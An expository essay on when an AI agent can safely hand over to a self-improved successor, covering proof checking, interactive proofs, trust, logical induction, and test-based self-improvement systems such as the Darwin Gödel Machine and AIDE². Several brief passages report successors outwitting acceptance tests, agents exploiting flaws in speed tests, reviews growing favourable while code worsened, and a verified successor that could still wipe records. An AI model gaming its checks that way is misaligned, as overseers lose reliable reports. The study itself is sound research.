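Milawa, a program that checks and finds mathematical proofs, has carried out hand-overs of this kind. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it begins with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in full. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one has to verify a proof of the *fidelity claim*, which is that whenever the new checker accepts a formula, there is a full proof of it that the original checker would accept. After ten such switches, the last checker can accept a whole proof strategy as a single step, so its proofs are much shorter. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to write down the full proof as long as it exists.

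*A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) reports that the original checker has 800 lines of code and that the hand-overs rely on proofs about its successors. These proofs contain 13,000 theorems, fill 8 gigabytes and take 16 hours to check. Even if the final checker were only twice as fast as the original, it would make up for those 16 hours in its first 16 hours of use, though this ignores the much greater effort of producing the proofs. The fidelity claims do not establish that the original checker is sound. Davis and Myreen proved its soundness separately with a different theorem prover, and their proof covers everything down to the machine code.

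### Checking without finding

Checking a proof takes at most polynomial time in its length, while finding it may mean searching through exponentially many candidates. Many programs that solve logical problems now print a *certificate*, a proof that a small, separate program can check. Davis and Myreen explain that the solver can then be huge and unreliable, because the checker will reject the certificate if the solver makes a mistake.

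In a hand-over, A could leave a small checker running after it stops. If the checker uses one unit of memory, B still has 69 of its 70 units of working space. B could then act only on conclusions it can certify, and certificates in Peano arithmetic might be far too long. But A can first prove that ACA₀ is conservative and then set the checker to accept proofs in ACA₀, which would preserve the gain from shorter proofs.

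Writing programs and proving them correct is also getting easier. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI systems could write programs together with proofs of their correctness in 82% of test cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. Easier proofs lower C in the break-even formula, so hand-overs with smaller gains or closer deadlines become worthwhile.

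Some claims have no known certificate that is convenient to check. Suppose B claims that two large network diagrams show different networks. If they showed the same network, B could prove it by listing which points correspond, but nobody knows an equally simple certificate for a difference. A can instead test B's claim using only coin flips and shuffling. A secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks B which diagram it came from. B can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same. If A repeats the test 100 times, the chance that B guesses correctly every time is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

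In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover that it does not trust. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier can use this method to check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. In a related method that Pudlak describes, the prover writes a proof in a special form and the verifier reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. *Neural Interactive Proofs* studies how a neural network can learn to be the verifier when the provers are more powerful networks.

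In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021), Carlson proposes that each generation of AI use interactive proofs to question its more capable successor. The probability that the successor deceives its maker could be as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Carlson suggests representing the axioms and rules that govern the successor's behaviour as prime numbers and checking claims about those numbers, which would turn safety into a mathematical question.

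The 2⁻¹⁰⁰ figure is only the chance that a false claim survives the questioning. It does not account for errors in the verifier's code or the possibility that B can see A's coin flips. Passing the questioning also does not show that the rules describe safe behaviour, that the numbers represent the rules correctly, or that B will run the program A asked about. B could answer every question about the network diagrams correctly and still wipe the warehouse's records after the hand-over. No finite computation can establish that everything B will ever conclude is true.

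## Trust that falls short of proof

A can hand over without proving B right if it expects B to do better on average. It should hand over if the value it expects when B decides, minus the value lost in building and checking B, is greater than the value it expects from carrying on itself. B may make mistakes, as long as A expects them to lose less value than B's advantages add.

### The value of free information

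B might have the advantage of observing something before it acts. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds similar arguments in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

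Suppose a warehouse freezer has a 30% chance of failing tonight. Leaving the stock in it is worth 100 if the freezer keeps working and 0 if it fails. Moving the stock is worth 60 either way. With no further information, leaving the stock is worth 70 on average, so A should leave it.

Now suppose A can first consult, at no cost, an alarm that is right 90% of the time whether or not the freezer is about to fail. The alarm will sound in 34% of cases, 27% in which the freezer fails and 7% in which it works. The table shows how much each combination of action and alarm contributes to the expected value.

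| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the stock | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Move the stock | 20.4 | 39.6 | 60 |
| Better of the two | 20.4 | 63 | 83.4 |

A should move the stock if the alarm sounds and leave it otherwise, which is worth 83.4. The alarm is therefore worth 13.4.

The general proof uses a table of the same kind, with a row for each action j and a column for each possible result k. To find the entry f(j, k), multiply the probability of each state by the probability of result k in that state and by the utility of action j in that state, then add these up. An agent that ignores the result has to pick one row. An agent that looks at the result can pick the largest entry in each column, which is never smaller than the entry in the best row. So

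Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the result. For example, an alarm that was right only 60% of the time would be worthless here. Even when it sounded, leaving the stock would contribute 28 and moving it 27.6, so A would always leave the stock.

The theorem extends to delegation. Suppose processing the alarm's signal takes 50 units of working space, so B can use the alarm and A can't. If A knows that B shares its probabilities and goals and will update correctly, A can value the hand-over at 83.4, as if A were going to consult the alarm itself. A gains 3.4 if building and checking B reduces that value by 10, but should carry on without B if it reduces it by 15. A does not have to know what B will observe or do, which is consistent with the Vingean principle.

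B's goals don't have to match A's exactly. B would make the same choices if it valued moving the stock at anything from 21 to 95. But if B misread the alarm and did the opposite of what it should, the hand-over would be worth only 7 + 39.6 = 46.6, much less than with no alarm. A therefore needs some reason to expect B to use its information well.

### When to let the successor choose

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out what A must believe about B's probabilities in order to prefer that B choose, whatever the decision. They assume B would use its probabilities to pursue A's goals, so their account does not help if B wants something else.

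A can have good reason to let B decide even when A should not adopt B's probabilities. The standard account of deference in philosophy is therefore too strict, since it says that A should adopt B's probabilities on learning what they are. Philosophers call this Reflection, but it is not the logicians' reflection principle. Suppose A gives a 50% chance to a fault in a pump, and knows that B will estimate 90% if there is a fault and 20% if there isn't. On learning that B's estimate is 90%, A should become certain of the fault rather than adopt the 90%. A should still let B decide whether to repair the pump, because B's estimate will be closer to the truth than A's in either case.

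B does not draw the same conclusion from its own estimate because it is unsure what that estimate is. A program might be unsure of its own estimate if it could not fully inspect its calculations. Dorst and colleagues call such experts *modest* and show that, under Reflection, A can never defer to an expert that might be modest.

They propose *total trust* instead. A totally trusts B if, for every quantity X and every number t, learning that B's estimate of X was at least t would make A's own estimate at least t. They prove that A totally trusts B exactly if, in every possible decision, A either prefers to let B choose or is indifferent between that and choosing itself. Total trust is also equivalent to A expecting B's estimates to be at least as accurate as A's own by every reasonable measure.

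Total trust requires two things:

- A's probabilities are an average of the sets of probabilities that A thinks B might have.
- Each of those sets is an average of what B would believe if it learned that this was its set and of the other sets that B thinks it might have.

For the pump, this means B's estimate has to be higher when there is a fault than when there isn't, and A's estimate has to lie between the two. The estimates of 90% and 20% meet both conditions. If B estimated 20% when there was a fault and 80% when there wasn't, it would take the losing side of every even bet.

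A successor can be better informed than its maker and still fail. We can adapt an example from Dorst and colleagues to a broken conveyor. The maker, A, gives 40% to a worn belt, 10% to a loose cable and 50% to a dead motor. If the motor works, the successor, B, will learn this and become 90% confident that the belt is the cause. If the motor is dead, B will learn nothing and keep A's probabilities. A expects B to have a better Brier score, which measures squared error, on every yes-or-no question about the cause.

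But once we rule out the motor, A's own probabilities imply an 80% chance that the belt is to blame, not 90%. Suppose a new belt costs 85 and is worth 100 if the old one is at fault. B will buy one whenever it finds that the motor works, and A expects each purchase to lose 5 on average, so A would do better to buy nothing. The same reasoning proves half of the equivalence, because whenever total trust fails, there is a price between B's estimate and A's at which A would not want B to choose.

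If the belt cost 70, however, A would expect each of B's purchases to gain 10, while A alone would never buy a belt. So A can hand over the job without total trust in B, as long as it expects B's decisions to come out ahead over the whole job.

Total trust is also hard to establish by asking one question at a time. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a case with three possible states in which A trusts B's probability for every yes-or-no question, even given the answer to another. Yet B will always accept a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on the state, although A expects the gamble to lose 0.26.

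### Probabilities for mathematics

The results so far assume that A knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If B's advantage is that it can calculate more, A must instead be uncertain about what B will calculate. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If a mathematical claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so A would have to be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

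*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers an alternative based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

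Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. It simulates a growing collection of traders, limits their losses, and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades can earn almost nothing. If it kept underpricing an easily recognisable series of theorems, a trader could keep buying them and profit once they were proved. So the prices must approach $1, often long before the proofs appear. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each about a 10% chance of being a 7.

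A logical inductor also comes to trust its later self in much the same sense as total trust. Its probability for a statement, conditional on its later considering that statement more than 95% likely, is eventually at least about 95%. Otherwise, a trader could profit from the difference between the present price and the later one. So if B runs A's algorithm on a faster machine, A has some reason to trust B's probabilities without knowing what they will be.

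This does not contradict Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove. An inductor that learns from proofs in Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Its probability for this claim tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The inductor does become confident that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of limited length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to there being no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The same is true of set theory, if it is consistent, even though it is stronger than the theory the inductor learns from.

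Löb's proof also relies on a self-referential sentence, and Garrabrant and colleagues analyze a similar one: "on day n, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 80%". The sentence would be false if the inductor were confident of it and true if the inductor doubted it. The inductor's probabilities approach 80% so closely that no trader can reliably tell whether they will fall above or below it. To allow for such sentences, the self-trust theorem replaces the sharp threshold for the later probability with a slightly blurred one.

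None of this proves that a hand-over is safe. The results describe what happens as time goes to infinity, and no program can calculate how long an inductor will take to become reliable. A has to choose a day to stop, and the inductor may be badly wrong on that day. The self-trust theorem also covers only later runs of the same algorithm, so it does not apply to a B with a different design. Even a B with accurate beliefs might pursue the wrong goals. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently.

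### Adding axioms without proof

A maker could give its successor a stronger theory without proof that the theory is sound. If A reasons in Peano arithmetic, it could give B the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom, B could give its own successor the consistency of B's theory as well, and so on. Each successor can then prove that its maker's theory is consistent, but no maker can prove this about its successor's theory.

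A line like this can grow stronger forever without adopting any false axioms. For chains that go in the other direction, however, *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem that if each theory in an endless chain extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, none of them can be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

Alan Turing introduced the idea of repeatedly adding consistency axioms, through the computable ordinals, to overcome Gödel's incompleteness theorems, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998). The theory at stage ω combines all the finite stages, the theory at stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that this combined theory is consistent, and so on. Turing set out the approach in his Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938).

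Turing proved a remarkable result about claims that every number passes some mechanical test. If such a claim F is true, then a theory at stage ω + 1 proves it, and we can work out from F which theory to use. But this is less useful than it sounds, because beyond the finite stages each theory depends on the program we use as a notation for the ordinal, and we can hide F in that program:

1. Write a program e that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on as long as every number passes. If a number fails, e prints a notation for the stage immediately after its own.
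2. Let T be the theory that combines all the stages e prints, and let T⁺ be T plus the axiom that T is consistent.
3. If F were false, e would print the notation for T⁺, so T would include T⁺. T would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3. Since T⁺ has the axiom that T is consistent, T⁺ proves F.

If F is true, then e is a notation for ω, and T⁺ is a theory at stage ω + 1. If F is false, T⁺ is inconsistent, so it proves F anyway. A has to know that F is true to know that e is a notation, so A can't use T⁺ to find out whether F is true. *Progressions of theories*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, makes the general point that a theory in such a progression expresses our knowledge only if we know that its notation is genuine.

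Solomon Feferman later replaced the consistency axioms with a form of the reflection principle. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) explains that the resulting progression proves every true sentence of arithmetic, and that no sentence needs a stage beyond ω^(ω^(ω + 1)). Here too, A would have to know which notations to trust. According to *Feferman Completeness*, if we allow only natural notations, the number of stages needed to reach a theory does reflect how strong the theory is.

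A line of successors could avoid the problem of notations by taking only finitely many steps. It would still gain strength, and some proofs would become enormously shorter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* notes that if the axioms of the original theory are true, so is every theory whose notation is genuine. The risk is therefore that the original theory was unsound.

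Giving B the seemingly harmless axiom that A's theory is consistent can be disastrous even when the axiom is true. Suppose A reasons in the consistent but unsound theory from earlier, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Because this theory contains Peano arithmetic, it also proves itself inconsistent. If B's theory adds the axiom that A's theory is consistent, it contradicts itself and proves everything, including that every action is safe.

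A has to weigh this risk against the gain. If A is 99.9% confident that its theory is sound, it should accept the new axiom only if the loss from an unsound theory would be less than 999 times the gain from a sound one. A logical inductor could assign a probability to consistency, but the probability it eventually settles on for a claim its theory can neither prove nor refute depends partly on how we set up the inductor.

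### Where the gain comes from

The new axiom alone is no reason for A to hand over to B, because A could add the axiom to its own theory and carry on at the same risk. Likewise, if A could consult the freezer alarm, it could earn the 83.4 without B. Trusting B doesn't make B more capable, but it may let A benefit from information or computation that A could not otherwise use.

Even then, if asking and deciding took no time or resources, A would do at least as well to ask B for its probabilities and make the decision itself, because A could always choose whatever B would have chosen. *local trust*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example in which you think there is a 40% chance of rain and consult a forecaster, Alice. If Alice's forecast is 75%, you should raise your estimate to 70%, because you know she is slightly overconfident. You would rather let Alice decide than rely on your original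 40%, but you would do better still to combine her forecast with what you know about her.

A hand-over is better than asking for advice only if keeping A running takes a lot of resources. In the earlier example of the machine with limited memory, the gain came from the memory A freed by stopping, and A had to trust B enough to give up the chance to correct it.

Trust can also save the time a proof would take. In that example, the hand-over took A 100 hours, 65 of them for the proof, and was not worthwhile with a deadline in 200 hours. If A skipped the proof, B would have 165 hours left and could complete 1,155 calculation-hours, compared with 800 if A carried on. Assuming that a faulty B would achieve nothing but do no other harm, A should hand over without a proof if it is more than about 69% confident that B works.

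## When the check can be wrong

If A skips the proof, it will usually rely on a quicker test, which will sometimes be wrong. An *acceptance test* is the procedure for deciding whether a proposed successor replaces the current agent. Suppose A considers 100 proposals, of which 10 are better than A and 90 are worse, and the test passes 90% of the better ones and 10% of the worse ones. A then accepts 9 better successors and 9 worse ones, so half of those it accepts are worse than A, even though the test classifies 90% of the proposals correctly.

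### When repeated acceptance pays

The line can still gain from such a test. If each good change adds 10 to what the line can do and each bad one removes 4, the 18 accepted changes add 90 − 36 = 54. That is a net gain if writing and testing each of the 100 proposals reduces that ability by less than 0.54.

More generally, let p be the share of proposals that are good, a and b the pass rates for good and bad proposals, g the value of a good change, l the loss from a bad one and c the cost of writing and testing a proposal. The expected gain per proposal is

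p·a·g − (1 − p)·b·l − c.

Good proposals will probably become rarer as the line of successors uses up the easy improvements. The table shows how this affects A's test if the test's pass rates stay the same.

| Good proposals in 100 | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | To break even before costs, a good change must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | As much as a bad one removes |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 2.1 times as much |
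| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 11 times as much |

A test that served A well could therefore make its later successors steadily worse. A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Of the original 100 proposals, 8.1 good ones and 0.9 bad ones would pass both tests on average, so 90% of the accepted changes would be good. If the second test made the same mistakes as the first, it would add work without filtering out any more bad changes.

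Averages are also misleading if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose 1% of bad changes leave a successor unable to write or test another one. Half of all accepted changes are bad, so each acceptance has a 0.5% chance of ending the line of successors, and after 138 acceptances the chance that it has ended is about 50%. A could guard against this by storing a copy of itself and a simple program that restores it, but the copy would take up some of the memory that the hand-over was supposed to free.

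Real tests can be much worse than A's. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coding agent project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour. A specially designed set of tests rejected 59.9% of them, but also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that left behaviour unchanged. If we count every change in behaviour as bad, the specially designed tests would accept about 36 bad successors and fewer than 10 good ones from A's 100 proposals.

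### Why no test is always right

Better tests make fewer mistakes, but Moser and colleagues prove that no test that always finishes can avoid both kinds of mistake for every possible proposal. In their model, an agent is a program with a true score that depends only on what the program does. The test is another program that takes A and a candidate B as input and accepts or rejects B. In their main example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

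Suppose some test accepted every improvement and rejected everything else. Let A be a program that outputs 0, so that A scores 0. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own code, so we can write a candidate B that works as follows:

1. B runs the test on A and B.
2. If the test accepts B, B outputs 0.
3. If the test rejects B, B outputs 1.

The test is wrong about B either way. If it accepts B, B scores 0 and is no improvement on A, and if it rejects B, B scores 1 and is an improvement.

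The same proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem about what programs compute. Their second theorem shows that an easier task is also impossible. Instead of judging every proposal, a search program only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one, and it can read the code that generates the list. But for any search program, there is a list that contains B once and otherwise only copies of A, where B outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if it does not. If the search program picks B, it has picked something no better than A, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

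A test can avoid accepting bad successors by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A more useful test accepts B only with a proof that it is better, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, this test never accepts a bad successor, but it misses infinitely many good ones. This is because a program could list all the provable improvements, but no program can list all the true ones, since A may score 0 by running forever and there is no general way to confirm that.

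Moser and colleagues also consider several ways of making the test harder to outwit:

- **Randomness.** Suppose a test flips coins and has at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong about any given proposal. If it always finishes, another program can go through every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept if this is at least a half. That program would be a perfect test, which is impossible.
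- **Secrecy.** Hiding the test's code may prevent anybody from writing the B that defeats it, but such a B still exists. A proposer that sees which proposals pass can also learn to predict the test.
- **Memory.** A test that changes as it gains experience is a fixed test at any given moment, and some B defeats it at that moment.
- **People.** A test that consults a person is not a program, so the theorems do not apply to it. They don't show that the person will judge correctly either.

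The result about randomness rules out a test with a low chance of error on *every* proposal, including ones written to defeat it. It doesn't rule out A's original test, whose 10% error rate was an average over the proposals A actually receives. The theorems therefore matter most when the proposer can anticipate the test, because an honest proposer that knows nothing about the test is unlikely to write B by accident.

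### What time limits restore

Perfect tests become possible if the score has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The test can then run A and B for T steps each and compare the results. If the number of proposals and the time to generate each one are also limited, a search program can try every proposal and will find an improvement if there is one.

The B from the proof no longer works because it has to run the test before it answers. The test takes more than T steps, so B runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the test can calculate them in advance.

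A test with a time limit measures only what happens within that limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of successors whose measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. The table shows their construction for ten tasks, where "fast" means within the time limit.

| Successor | Solved fast | Solved slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
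| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each successor speeds up one task and loses the ability to do another. Even if nobody is trying to deceive it, a test that is perfect within its time limit accepts every change, and the line of successors ends up able to do half of what it could do at first.

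Whether this counts as a loss depends on the measure of capability. If the successors will always work within the time limit, the measured score is the right one, and the line has gone from useless to solving half its tasks. If they will have longer, A has been measuring the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. Pu and colleagues cite a similar failure in practice, in which an AI system's code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse.

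In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next self-modification. Limited checks can approve every stage of a system that violates the property throughout. The theorem does not rule out a guarantee for a particular system, so Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety. For example, Milawa's checkers accepted new kinds of proof after each hand-over, and each switch still came with a proof that the new checker was as reliable as the original.

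### Better search or a wider range

Even an error-free test doesn't establish what a higher score means. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes an agent that finds acceptable solutions more easily from one that can solve tasks for which no solution was previously permitted.

Lu illustrates the difference with small programs that combine four or eight true-or-false inputs through a tree of logic gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. An agent has to change the gates so that the program computes a given function. The checker compares the program with the function on every possible combination of inputs and returns the first one on which they differ, if any. One version of the agent tries candidate programs in order and ignores what the checker returns. The other remembers each returned combination and skips any candidate that gets it wrong.

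With eight inputs and permission to change all seven gates, the agents can reach 2,187 different functions. The first version needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average, and the second needed 10.42. Over 36,864 paired runs, which also covered smaller programs and narrower permissions, the second version never solved a task that the first could not. It did more work between calls, so it reduced total work much less than it reduced calls.

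Wider permissions, by contrast, make new tasks possible. If the agent can change only the four gates next to the inputs, it can reach 81 functions. However well it searches, it cannot reach "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are", because the final gate has to be OR and the agent has no permission to change it.

A higher benchmark score alone does not show whether a successor searches better or can do things its maker never could.

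Lu also proves that repeating a randomized check and taking the majority verdict is more reliable than running it once, and doesn't change which tasks the agent can solve. The repetitions must be independent, so asking the same AI judge many times may not help. When an agent chooses a successor by its score, Lu recommends comparing the old and new agents on fresh tasks, allowing for differences between the tests and real use, and limiting the chance of a mistake over the whole series of choices. A thousand choices, each with a 1% chance of error, would produce about ten mistakes on average.

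### Models that check their own steps

An agent can also apply an acceptance test to each step of its own work. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied this in very small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. After each step, the model labelled its work correct or incorrect, and it retried any step it labelled incorrect.

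Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is correct, r the chance that the model rejects a correct step and w the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If it can retry as often as it likes, the chance that the step it eventually accepts is correct is

μ(1 − r) / (μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)w).

This is higher than μ exactly when r + w is less than 1, as Yu and colleagues prove, so the checking only has to be better than guessing. For example, a model that gets 90% of its steps right will complete a ten-step problem 35% of the time. If it checks each step and makes each kind of error 20% of the time, it will succeed 76% of the time.

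A's original test easily meets this condition, since r + w is only 0.2, and it raises the share of good changes from 10% to 50%. The line could still end up worse off for using it, because a maker can choose to change nothing, so an accepted change has to be better than no change. By contrast, a model solving a problem has to take some step, so checking helps if it does better than taking the first step that comes up.

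Accepting wrong steps makes the answer less accurate, while rejecting correct ones wastes time. In the example, the model rejects 20% of correct steps, and a successful solution takes 13.5 attempts on average. If it rejected 60%, a successful solution would take 26.3. With a limited budget, false rejections can therefore do more harm than false acceptances.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Retrying rejected steps made the two larger model sizes more accurate on hard problems but did not help the smallest. One of the smallest models did badly at multiplication because it rejected too many correct steps. The best Sudoku model, with 4 million parameters, matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. The best multiplication model, with 16 million parameters, beat DeepSeek-R1 on numbers of up to eight digits, the range the smaller model had trained on. Learning to check also made some models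 better at proposing steps, even when they did not check their work during the test.

Some of the models could also undo earlier steps after several rejections. This helped with Sudoku, where a wrong entry often breaks a visible rule, but not with multiplication, where finding a mistake means redoing the earlier calculations. A line of successors that keeps old versions would face the same problem, because it can return to an earlier version only if it detects that something has gone wrong.

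Yu and colleagues then trained the models further with rewards for correct final answers. Accuracy improved on hard problems like those used in training but hardly changed on problems with nine- or ten-digit numbers. The models rejected fewer correct steps and accepted more wrong ones, so the check had become more lenient rather than more accurate. The same could happen in any line of agents in which each successor inherits both the work and the job of checking it.

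### Testing in place of proof

Several recent systems keep the Gödel machine's idea of an agent that rewrites its own code but replace its proofs with tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents one that improves coding agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) changes how such a system chooses which agents to build on. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², which improves agents that do AI research. In all three, an agent consists of a language model and the code around it, including its instructions, tools and way of working, and only the code changes.

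| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited by each successor | Its parent's code | Its parent's code | The code of the best agent so far |
| Fixed throughout | Language models, rules for keeping agents and choosing parents | Language models, rules for choosing parents and tests | Language models, acceptance rule, author of the rewrites |
| Author of each successor | Its parent | Its parent | A research agent designed by people |
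| Judge | Coding benchmarks | Coding benchmarks | Hidden data from research tasks |

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. At each step, it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, chooses a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. To save money, every agent starts with ten test tasks, and only the more promising agents go on to larger sets.

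After 80 steps, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the improvement was general, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having trained on it. The improvement also held with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%.

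Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon slowed. This is close to the comparison that defines the net capability gain, because it shows what the maker achieves by continuing for the same number of steps. In the other version, each agent replaced its predecessor without an archive, as in a true hand-over, and a bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent in the full system had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a test that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended the line that led to that agent.

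The archive works partly because the makers remain available for another attempt. Keeping them available takes few resources when an agent is a small amount of code and the resource-intensive language model is shared. It would be harder if a maker had to give up most of its memory to its successor.

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents that are better at coding will also be better at improving themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the measure used to choose parents with the best score that any of an agent's descendants later reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.444 for a similar system called SICA and only 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in the descendants' best scores. A test of how well B does its job is therefore a poor guide to how good B's successors will be.

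The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 4 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 30 out of 40, while another passes 6 out of 10 and its descendants pass 16 out of 40. The first agent has the lower score, but it and its descendants passed 68% of their tests, compared with 44% for the second agent and its descendants, so the system will tend to build on the first. With some results removed to make the comparison fair, this pooled pass rate had a correlation of 0.778 with the quality of later descendants.

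All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and each was limited to 800 individual tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA broke down partway through. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks, but its saving in computing time is more convincing, since it used 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231. In a longer run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced an agent that solved 40.1% of a set of unseen tasks. The run's starting agent solved 34.8%, and a leading agent designed by people solved 39.6% with the same language model.

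These scores are no longer the best. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a newer system that solves 78.3% of the same 60 tasks and 93.3% of Polyglot. That system uses a different language model, so the scores do not show how much of the difference comes from better self-improvement.

Family results don't help A much in deciding whether to hand over to B, because B has no descendants yet. A would have to let B write several successors and test them before stopping, which adds work to the check.

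### Hidden tests

AIDE² makes its test harder to exploit. Each research agent works on a set of tasks within a fixed budget and sees one set of scores along the way, but the system grades its final solutions on hidden data. A rewritten agent replaces the current one only if its average grade is higher. In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-designed agent, which had taken two years to develop, scored 0.749.

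The number of accepted rewrites can overstate how much an agent has improved, because a rewrite can be accepted by chance. If no rewrite made any difference and the grades varied only by chance, the second grade would have a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. Over 100 grades, we should expect 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about four, new records. Srikanth and colleagues report two more runs, which accepted two and four rewrites. They also warn that a single lucky grade can derail a run, because the wrongly accepted agent becomes the basis for all later rewrites.

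Much better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the agents. The final agent did at least as well as the human-designed agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. An earlier agent from the same run did better than the final one on two of the four, so the last accepted successor was not always the best.

The agents also became less likely to exploit flaws in a test. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small pieces of code and checked whether the code was still faster when it ran inside a larger program. The share of cases in which an agent improved the measured speed without a matching real gain fell from 55% to 32%. The share for the agent designed by people was 39%, but with only 38 cases, that is about three more than the final agent's.

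Because the budgets were fixed, the new agents can't have done better simply by using more resources on each task. But the budgets don't include the resources used in the eight-day search, which the new agents would have to make up for through later work before the line had a net gain.

AIDE² is also less recursive than its name suggests, because the agent designed by people wrote all the rewrites in the main run. To find out whether a successor could write better ones, Srikanth and colleagues took an agent from halfway through the run, which had become better at research, and compared it with the original agent. Each had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the successor and 0.782 for the original agent, and the results varied too much to show which was better at producing successors.

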